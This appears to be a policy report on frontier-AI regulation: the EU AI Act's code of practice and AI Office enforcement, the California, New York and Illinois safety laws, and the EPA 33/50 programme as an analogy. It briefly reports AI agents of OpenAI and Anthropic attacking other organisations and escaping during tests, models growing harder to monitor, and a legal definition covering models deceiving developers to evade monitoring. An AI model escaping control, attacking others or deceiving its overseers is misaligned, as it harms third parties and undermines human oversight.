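1. It adopts a Safety and Security Framework that describes how it manages systemic risks, puts it into practice, keeps it up to date and notifies the AI Office of it.

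2. It identifies the risks that its model could create and writes a scenario for each.

3. It analyses each risk. This means gathering evidence that doesn't depend on the particular model, testing the model, working out how the harm could come about and estimating how serious and likely it is.

4. It compares the results with criteria for acceptable risk that it has set in advance, then decides whether to go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model.

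5. It adds safeguards and protects the model against theft.

6. It sends the AI Office a Model Report on the risks and safeguards before it puts the model on the market, and keeps the report current afterwards.

7. It monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents "without undue delay".

The company must also assign responsibility for all this, provide the people and money, and publish summaries of its framework and reports where necessary.

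The Model Report has the clearest deadline, because developers must send it by launch day. Under the Transparency chapter, a developer should normally give companies that build on its model the information they need within 14 days of a request, and it must keep old versions of its documentation for ten years.

Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments, including each company's freedom to set its own criteria for acceptable risk. But under the code, each company sends its framework to an office that can ask how the company chose its criteria and can test the model.

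Virkkunen has described outside testing as an obligation for very capable models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all signed the code, so they had already accepted outside scrutiny in Europe when they promised external auditors in the White House accord of September 2026. Part of what looked new in the accord was already required by EU law, although the accord's auditors assess a company's controls and the European rule concerns tests of the model.

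The security commitment covers ordinary precautions in detail. ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, mentions multi-factor authentication and limits on sharing devices and accounts. The commitment also has an odd exemption for any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible enough, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one, but the exemption grows every time somebody publishes a stronger open model. If a Chinese developer released an open model that beat a French company's best one, the French company's promise to guard its weights would lapse.

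### Who signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. It did not explain why the list had shrunk. The 21 include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with smaller European companies such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. Meta had announced beforehand that it would not sign. No Chinese developer is on the list.

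The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more certainty, which is a good reason to sign, especially for a company that already does most of what the code requires. But signing also has a drawback, because the code's commitments are much more detailed than the Act and the AI Office will hold signatories to them. xAI accepted the safety duties, which are the longest and most technical set, but not those on transparency and copyright, which suggests that safety was not its main objection.

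IBM and Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the European code, but according to METR's December 2025 count, neither had published a frontier safety framework. They could still be complying with the code, because its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and a company that has such a model sends its framework to the AI Office, where outsiders can't see it.

Companies' signatures on the code gave the Commission some influence even before it could penalise anyone. In April 2026 it was talking to Anthropic about models with strong cyber capabilities that were not yet available in Europe. RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* reports that a Commission spokesman cited Anthropic's commitment to the code and its obligation to assess and reduce risks. But access to the models still depended on each company. OpenAI gave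 the Commission access to a new model, while European officials lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals.

A separate code on labelling AI-generated content had more than 180 signatories by August 2026. Labelling rules affect far more companies than frontier safety rules do, and labelling content usually costs less than running model evaluations.

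### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office's powers over developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties did. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model, require the developer to fix a problem and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. The AI Office must wait until August 2027 to enforce the rules for models that were on the market before August 2025. The end of the grace period described in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) therefore applies only to newer models.

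The Act caps fines at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could in theory be fined more than it earns in a year, though officials would have to consider whether such a fine was proportionate. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a single payment.

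The power to evaluate models is probably the Commission's most valuable one for safety. Under the AI Act, officials must give reasons for requesting access and set a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out details such as how the Commission chooses independent experts and how a company can see and respond to the evidence against it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The draft regulation allowed the Commission to request access to source code, model weights and the computers that run the model, according to the law firm CMS. Britain's AI Security Institute has more testing experience but no such right of access.

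The AI Office can also learn about problems from people other than the developer:

- Engineers, contractors and other insiders can report anonymously through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are.
- Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about that model's developer.
- A panel of 60 independent scientists can ask the Commission to request information.

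Members of the public have fewer options. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the general complaints tool does not cover the duties on general-purpose models.

### The first requests

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in Europe, found them harder to answer than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested.

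Most of the companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules and supply a summary of their training data. Mondaq reports that these companies had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The law had required publication for a year by then. Some may have had only older models, which get another year, but the number of companies suggests that a legal duty without enforcement can work much like a voluntary promise.

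The Commission sent questions about safety to some developers of the most advanced models. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen said that not every developer received a request because the Commission had been in close contact with some of them for months.

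She told journalists in Lisbon that all the leading companies had replied by early November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. CAICT, which had no penalty to threaten, never heard from some of its signatories. The comparison is loose because the Commission was asking some of the richest companies in the industry, which can easily afford to write a reply.

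#### Questions about the summer's attacks

OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily given the Commission documents about their agents' attacks on other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. This is a rare case of the same officials asking the same companies about the same events, first without compulsion and then with it.

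On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies further questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, which ones affected Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had filed incident reports, as the law requires. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. Fines can discourage companies from hiding incidents but can't make them report incidents they haven't noticed. To address those, the AI Office would have to examine how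 companies monitor their agents, which is presumably why so many of its questions are about monitoring.

The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and a spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

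#### Does the Act cover testing?

Any formal case will face the difficult question of whether the AI Act applies to the attacks, which happened during tests. The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption covers testing. If they are right, the AI Office cannot regulate a model until it goes on the market, even though the model may run with fewer safeguards during testing.

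The opposing argument rests on Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from development as well as from use. A developer can't do that without controlling its test environment. Bloomberg's sources similarly say the attacks could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. OpenAI's position also looks weaker for the one of its two models that had already been released.

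The code is clearer than the Act on this point. Its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to track and report serious incidents, and to apply safeguards, "along the entire model lifecycle". However, the code cannot extend the Act. If a court decided that the exemption covers these tests, the two companies would have broken only voluntary promises. The AI Office's best argument is probably that the code shows how the industry understood Article 55 when it signed.

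### A binding request and a voluntary one

The Commission's requests cover much the same subjects as CAICT's in 2025 and the OECD's questionnaire, but the terms are very different.

| | Binding request under the AI Act | Voluntary request |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 91, with the purpose stated in the request | None |
| Deadline | Fixed in the request, with a possible fine for not answering | Sometimes fixed, but a company can ignore it |
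| Penalty for a false answer | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Usually none, though the OECD can remove a company from its list, and consumer law may apply to published claims |
| Confidentiality | Officials have a legal duty to protect trade secrets | Depends on what the body promises |
| Next step | An evaluation of the model, then orders or a fine | Another request |

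Euractiv writes that the Commission would send a second request before it could fine a company for not answering. Officials may do this in practice, but Article 101 already allows a fine for failing to comply with a request. The title "Simple request" could mislead a company because the Act also has a different kind of simple request, for finished AI systems, which companies are free to ignore.

The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it sends a request. This can prevent badly worded questions and evasive answers, and it preserves some of the informality that technical bodies rely on, although the developer knows that a formal demand could follow.

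A company has much less reason to withhold its safety tests from officials who are legally required to keep them secret, which solves a problem that CAICT couldn't. But the public learns very little. The Commission did not even name the companies that received the August requests, whereas anyone can read OpenAI's report to the OECD. A customer comparing two developers would learn more from the voluntary questionnaire, despite its vague answers.

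### Criticisms and replies

The most common complaint is that Europe has been slow. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported at the end of July that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, had accused Europe of responding to the Hugging Face attack with "silence". The Commission did not yet have the power to fine anyone, and it used its new powers within about three weeks of getting them, which is quick for a regulator. However, legislators chose the one-year gap between the duties and their enforcement, and frontier models improved a great deal in that year.

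Researchers and campaign groups want the Commission to be firmer. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind a letter to the Commission, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. A Commission official had already said that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. That approach can get problems fixed faster than litigation, and the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic show that officials are willing to go further when dialogue produces too little. The critics will have a stronger case if formal proceedings are delayed well into 2027.

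Developers, by contrast, worry that fixed rules will fall behind the technology and burden the companies that follow them. According to *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026), Google DeepMind and Anthropic want industry to lead on safety standards alongside government oversight, and argue that this would avoid a competitive race to the bottom. The code already partly addresses these concerns. Smaller developers can submit shorter Model Reports, and signatories meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office to agree on how to apply the text. But an industry standard without enforcement would recreate the situation that Anthropic found unworkable when it dropped its pledge to pause.

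The code is vague in places. Frameworks must be "state-of-the-art", safeguards "appropriate" and risks "acceptable", and engineers could reasonably disagree about all three terms. The drafters avoided fixed numbers because they might be out of date within months, a risk Chinese officials accepted when they required at least 2,000 test questions. General terms let the AI Office demand more as models improve, but a company's lawyers can also use them to argue that it has done enough. Only decisions in real cases will settle what the terms mean, and there have been none yet.

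The EU's capacity to check developers' claims may be the hardest problem. In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, The Future Society and other groups pointed out that the most demanding duties still rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office has a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, and it can hire independent experts for evaluations and draw on the panel of 60 scientists. These people can judge technical claims, but the tests still have to be run, and by early December the Commission had not announced an evaluation of any model under its new powers.

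Enforcement also strains relations with the United States. After the Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a digital competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. Both companies facing possible proceedings under the AI Act are American. If the Commission worried about tariffs, it could delay a decision or choose a small fine, and outsiders would find it difficult to tell whether it was being careful about the law or trying to avoid American retaliation.

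#### What the Omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as those used to screen job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into regulated products. The delay gives companies more time to prepare, but people whom these systems are used to assess will wait longer for protection.

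The Omnibus gave makers of recruitment software another year or more to comply, but it did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, and it gave the AI Office more to supervise. The office now has sole responsibility for AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect these systems' operators and impose daily penalties, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). Under draft rules published in October, each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period in which the Commission can fine operators, up to a limit of ten years.

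## California, New York and Illinois: safety commitments made law

In September 2025 California became the first US state to pass a law on the safety of frontier models. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

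In the findings of *SB 53* (2025), as published on GovBuddy, legislators acknowledged that the major developers already met the act's main requirement voluntarily by publishing frontier safety frameworks. The problem, in their view, was that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail.

### Which developers SB 53 covers

The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later training counts, so a developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations initially and 3 × 10^25 more to improve the model would exceed the threshold. Any company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

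Most of the duties apply only to large developers. Smaller developers must still report serious incidents, avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risks, and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. But the act's fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that concealed an incident would break the law without risking a fine under it.

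California's SB 53 applies without a company's consent, but it doesn't cover every company that made voluntary commitments. IBM and Samsung signed the Seoul commitments but, by METR's count in December 2025, had not published a safety framework. Both earn far more than the law's threshold of $500 million a year, but SB 53 would require a framework from them only if they also trained a large enough model.

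The act also covers a narrow set of harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. The definition does not cover discrimination or loss of privacy, which companies promised the White House in 2023 that they would research.

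### How the duties differ from the promises

| Subject | Voluntary promise | SB 53, for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Seoul, 2024: publish one by the next summit | Publish one, follow it, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days |
| Reports on new models | White House, 2023: publish reports on the capabilities, limits and safety tests of important new models | Publish a report by the day of release, with summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
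| Models that are too dangerous | Seoul, 2024: do not develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot sufficiently reduce | No such ban, but the framework must describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards before release |

The duty to follow the framework is the biggest change. If a developer's framework requires two outside red-teaming exercises before a release and the developer releases a model after one, California's attorney general can sue under SB 53 for a penalty of up to $1 million, whereas critics could only complain under the Seoul commitments.

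California's law is weaker than the Seoul promise on dangerous models. A company that copies its Seoul promise into its framework makes the promise enforceable in California, but it does not have to do so. The framework must cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights and the dangers of models that the company uses internally, but the company decides what to write about each.

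Companies can also weaken their frameworks later. SB 53 would allow a change like Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause, as long as the developer published the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic explained its decision publicly anyway, so the requirement will matter more for developers that would rather make such changes quietly.

### Incidents and whistleblowers

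SB 53 also gives the state information that companies did not publish under the earlier commitments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

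The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if its models' behaviour met the deception test. The same is probably true of most losses of control described in California's lawsuit.

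Legislators chose this narrow scope. An analysis from the California State Assembly lists amendments that limited some types of incident to those that cause harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. A narrow definition reduces the number of trivial reports the office receives, but it also excludes many near-misses. The voluntary guidance that federal agencies published in October 2026 is broader, covering near-misses and escapes that hurt nobody.

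The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them, or silence them by contract, for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous disclosures and share those disclosures with directors every quarter. Engineers without these safety duties have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

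None of the eight White House promises of 2023 protected whistleblowers. California needs their reports because SB 53 does not require audits, and an insider may be the only person who can tell the state that a company is ignoring its framework. An earlier draft of the act would have required audits from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to another analysis from the California State Assembly.

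### What the first year shows

Most of the leading developers had published a framework before Newsom signed SB 53, so the law's effect on publication is easier to see in companies that had never published one, and in what the others changed after January 2026.

Outsiders can't yet count the incidents because reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from California's public records law, and the office doesn't have to produce its first annual summary until January 2027. The summary will combine the reports and leave out names, as CAICT's did, but California's officials will know which company reported what.

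The most prominent state case against a developer, California's suit against OpenAI, doesn't depend on the new duties. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which is close to what Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. It also lets him seek only a fine, not the court-ordered changes he wants.

The fine is small for the largest developers. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum is 3%. Several violations would cost more, but a company that size would probably worry more about the publicity and about having to produce its internal documents in court.

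### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 while objecting that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the legislature then amended the act to align it with California's. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026 by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it in July.

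| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
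| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

In New York, a framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, according to the amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. California requires only a description of the company's approach. The phrase "in detail" could help New York's officials reject a vague framework.

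Large developers also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement of their owners and contacts and paying a share of the new office's costs. This is a little like China's filing procedure, except that New York does not test the model first. The fees could pay for specialists who can judge what the companies submit. Illinois has similar filing requirements and fees.

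#### The Illinois audits

The law firm Cooley, in Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes the Illinois law as a move from companies' own documents to independent verification. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the official title of SB 315, an audit works like this:

1. The developer hires an auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

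2. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and can restrict note-taking.

3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, explains any material deviation and assesses its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority.

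4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

A developer that skips the audit can be liable for a fine, which the White House accord doesn't provide for.

A developer that sets a very high threshold for unacceptable risk could still pass the audit, because the auditor compares its conduct with the act and with the developer's own framework. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as under the White House accord.

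OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, according to ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*, and Anthropic said the law formalised several measures that leading developers already followed. If so, it requires relatively little new work from these companies and makes less careful competitors take the same measures. This serves the companies' own interests, but it is also a good argument for having such a law.

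### Private verifiers in California

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about the organisations that check AI systems. SB 813 allows California's Government Operations Agency to designate "independent verification organizations". By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for their expertise and independence, and procedures for suspending or removing one that misrepresents its work or has a serious conflict of interest, according to the bill text on GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026).

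AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct the audits AB 1405 covers without registering. People will be able to report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

Together, the laws create private verifiers under public oversight, but the state will oversee who the verifiers are and how they behave more closely than how they test models. Each applicant for designation proposes its own benchmarks and methods. An earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a state commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems, according to the California State Assembly, but the final law doesn't create one. Two designated organisations could therefore test the same model differently and reach opposite conclusions.

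The rules on auditor independence also became looser. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the company the following month has a reason to be lenient, although a general ban on relationships that would impair independence may cover the worst cases.

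SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier. A developer might still hire one because, if someone sues over harm from its model, the court can consider an audit carried out to an identified standard, though the audit wouldn't be conclusive. Demand for auditors is firmer in Illinois, but the first audits there will begin a year before California's registry has to open.

The Government Operations Agency estimated that public oversight of auditors under the July 2025 version of AB 1405 would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The upper figure equals the annual budget of the federal centre that tests frontier models.

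### Objections to the state laws

Differences between the three state laws are a modest problem for developers so far. The laws use the same computing threshold, revenue limit and definition of catastrophic risk, and much of their text is identical. A company can meet all three incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, and have its practices audited once a year for Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws have in effect created a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in these states anyway. Still, developers may have to follow a different law in every state, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, warn of an "emerging patchwork". This objection would become much stronger if a fourth state chose a different definition or required a conflicting test.

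Compliance costs are proportionally highest for the smallest companies that the laws fully cover. If the paperwork and audits cost $5 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it on them, while one with $20 billion would spend 0.025%. Start-ups below the revenue limit avoid most of these costs. Developers can put the required information in the technical documents they already publish with a new model, so those that kept their earlier promises have less new work.

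The hardest objection to answer is that the laws require disclosure without setting a level of safety. Chinese rules set a pass mark for a chatbot's answers, but none of the three state laws sets a numerical limit on how likely a frontier model may be to help someone build a weapon. A developer could publish a frank report on a dangerous model and still comply when releasing the model, provided that its framework allowed the release. California's legislators accepted that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", according to the findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

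Supporters can reply that nobody yet knows where to set such a limit, and that legislators will choose better after a few years of incident reports and audits. This is reasonable for a first law, but less convincing if incidents are defined so narrowly that few are reported. Penalising companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them an incentive to promise less, and only a minimum standard would fully remove that incentive.

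### The dispute over federal pre-emption

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order's purpose was to avoid "50 discordant" state standards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

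An executive order can't repeal a state law. The agencies would have to persuade a court that the law was invalid, or Congress would have to pass a statute overriding it. The White House accord is a voluntary agreement, so it doesn't invalidate or override state laws.

The states continued to legislate despite the order. New York finished its amendments in March 2026, Illinois passed its law with bipartisan support, and California added its two laws on verifiers in September. Newsom had defended SB 53 partly by pointing to the lack of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A year later, Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said in a statement published by the California State Senate that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks.

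All three laws leave room for federal rules. California and New York can let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting instead of the state's rules if it is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses this option but doesn't follow the federal text violates state law, even if that text is only voluntary guidance elsewhere. The federal guidance of October 2026 would probably need a firm reporting deadline to qualify.

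Illinois will accept a federal law in place of its own only if the federal law also requires independent audits. If a federal law required only disclosure, the Illinois audit requirement would still apply unless Congress expressly overrode it.

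## Chemical industry programmes: measured effects of voluntary pledges

Nobody has yet shown whether AI safety commitments make developers behave more safely. The researchers who scored companies on their White House promises measured only what the companies published, and most leading developers have signed some commitment, which leaves few similar companies to compare them with. American chemical companies made comparable promises around 1990, while thousands of others did not. Both groups had to report their pollution to the government, so economists could test whether the promises affected it.

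### The reporting law

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the United States passed a law that addressed concerns raised by the accident and authorised the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of toxic releases, according to *Toxic Substances* by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Alumni Association. The EPA runs the inventory. Plants that handle listed chemicals above certain thresholds must report every year, according to the EPA's *Toxic Chemical Release Reporting*.

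In the 1990s, a plant with at least ten full-time workers had to report if in one year it made or processed 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical, or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*).

The inventory relies on companies to report their own emissions, and some may do so more carefully than others. It also omits each plant's output, so a plant that became cleaner can look the same as one that produced less. But companies had to report whether or not they had made a pledge, which made it possible to compare those that had with those that hadn't.

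Vidovic and Khanna (2011) relied on these mandatory reports for this reason. They cite research showing that companies' voluntary disclosures of greenhouse gas reductions were strategically biased and might be only greenwash. A study based on participants' own accounts of their progress would have had the same weakness as CAICT's 43 practices.

### The 33/50 programme

In 1991, under its 33/50 programme, the EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. The name comes from the programme's national goals of a 33% reduction by 1992 and 50% by 1995, both from 1988 levels. Companies chose their own targets, and some made only a general commitment.

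The EPA called participation "enforcement neutral", in a statement quoted by Innes and Sam (2008). Officially, companies that declined would get no special scrutiny, and those that joined would get recognition but no relief from normal enforcement.

The EPA wrote first to the 509 companies with the largest releases, then to thousands more. Its *33/50 Program The Final Record* (1999) reports 1,294 participants, which were only 13% of the eligible companies but the source of 62% of the 1988 releases. Of the first 509 companies, 64% joined, compared with less than 14% of the smaller ones.

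Releases fell from 1,496 million pounds in 1988 to 748 million in 1994, so the country reached the 50% goal a year early. By 1995, participants had cut their releases by 64% and non-participants by 40%. The EPA credited the success mainly to the participants' efforts.

Some of the reduction was not voluntary. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and the United States banned their production by January 1996 to comply with an international treaty. One of them, a solvent called 1,1,1-trichloroethane, accounted for about a fifth of the total reduction. The other 15 chemicals still fell by half between 1988 and 1995, so the ban can't explain the whole reduction.

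### How a trend can look like an effect

The 24-percentage-point difference between 64% and 40% is not a reliable measure of the programme's effect, because releases had been falling since 1988 and the EPA sent its first invitations only in March 1991. The agency's totals show how much this earlier decline matters. Releases are in millions of pounds, and the last three rows are calculated from the totals.

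| | Participants | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| Releases in 1988 | 935 | 562 |
| Releases in 1990 | 743 | 522 |
| Releases in 1995 | 338 | 335 |
| Average yearly fall, 1988–1990 | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Average yearly fall, 1990–1995 | 14.6% | 8.5% |
| Releases in 1995 if the earlier pace had continued | 420 | 434 |

Participants were already cutting their releases three times as fast as non-participants before anyone asked them to join. If they had continued at that rate, they would have released about 420 million pounds in 1995. They released 338 million, about 20% less, and the difference could be the effect of the programme.

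However, non-participants ended up 23% below their own earlier trend. Whatever sped up reductions in the early 1990s seems to have affected companies that never joined at least as much, so by this rough method the programme had no visible effect.

The method has problems of its own. Two years is a short time to establish a trend, and participants may have made their cheapest cuts first, which would make later cuts harder to speed up. The EPA had also invited most of the non-participants, and its letter may have prompted some of them to clean up without joining. If so, comparing the two groups would understate the programme's effect.

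Selective joining can make a programme look effective even when releases have no underlying trend. Suppose a plant normally releases 100 tonnes a year but released 150 in 1988 because of a faulty valve. The EPA notices the high figure and invites the company to join, and it does. The plant repairs the valve, as it would have done anyway, and releases 100 tonnes the next year, which is recorded as a one-third cut by a participant.

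### Why the studies disagree

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that participating firms in the US chemical industry reduced their toxic releases more than non-participants did, after adjusting for differences between firms and for self-selection. They also found that firms had strong incentives to join, because they could gain public recognition and might avoid liabilities and the cost of complying with mandatory rules. The wish to avoid these liabilities and costs fits the shadow of hierarchy, in which the threat of regulation encourages voluntary action.

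Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, reached the opposite conclusion. (The 1999 study is by a different Khanna, Madhu.) Vidovic and Khanna examined manufacturers from 19 industry groups that the EPA had invited to join the programme in 1991. They found that the programme may have attracted some of the worst polluters, but that the fall in emissions from 1991 to 1995 came from a trend independent of the programme.

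The studies disagree largely because they treat time differently. Innes and Sam point out that the effect disappears once the analysis includes time effects, which account for changes that affect all firms in a given year, such as a new regulation, a recession or a cheaper solvent. The equivalent step in the table above is to notice that non-participants sped up too.

The measured effect also depends on which plants count as participants. In *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), Madhu Khanna and Xiang Bi used plant-level participation records and found that participants cut releases significantly faster than non-participants. The effect was weaker with company-level records.

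Suppose a company has ten plants of equal size and enrols three in a voluntary programme. Those three cut their releases by 50%, while the other seven cut theirs by 20%, the same as plants at companies that never joined. A plant-level study would find a 30-point difference between enrolled plants and the rest. A company-level study would compare the company's average cut of 29% with the 20% at non-member companies and find a difference of only 9 points. The plant-level figure may still overstate the programme's effect, because the company may have enrolled the three plants it already planned to modernise.

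Even an accurate total may not show where the pollution went. The programme did not count chemicals sent elsewhere to be recycled or burned for energy, so a plant could record a reduction by sending its waste solvent to a furnace. Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, therefore analysed emissions separately by medium, such as air or water, to look for substitution, and used mapping data to study which communities the changes affected.

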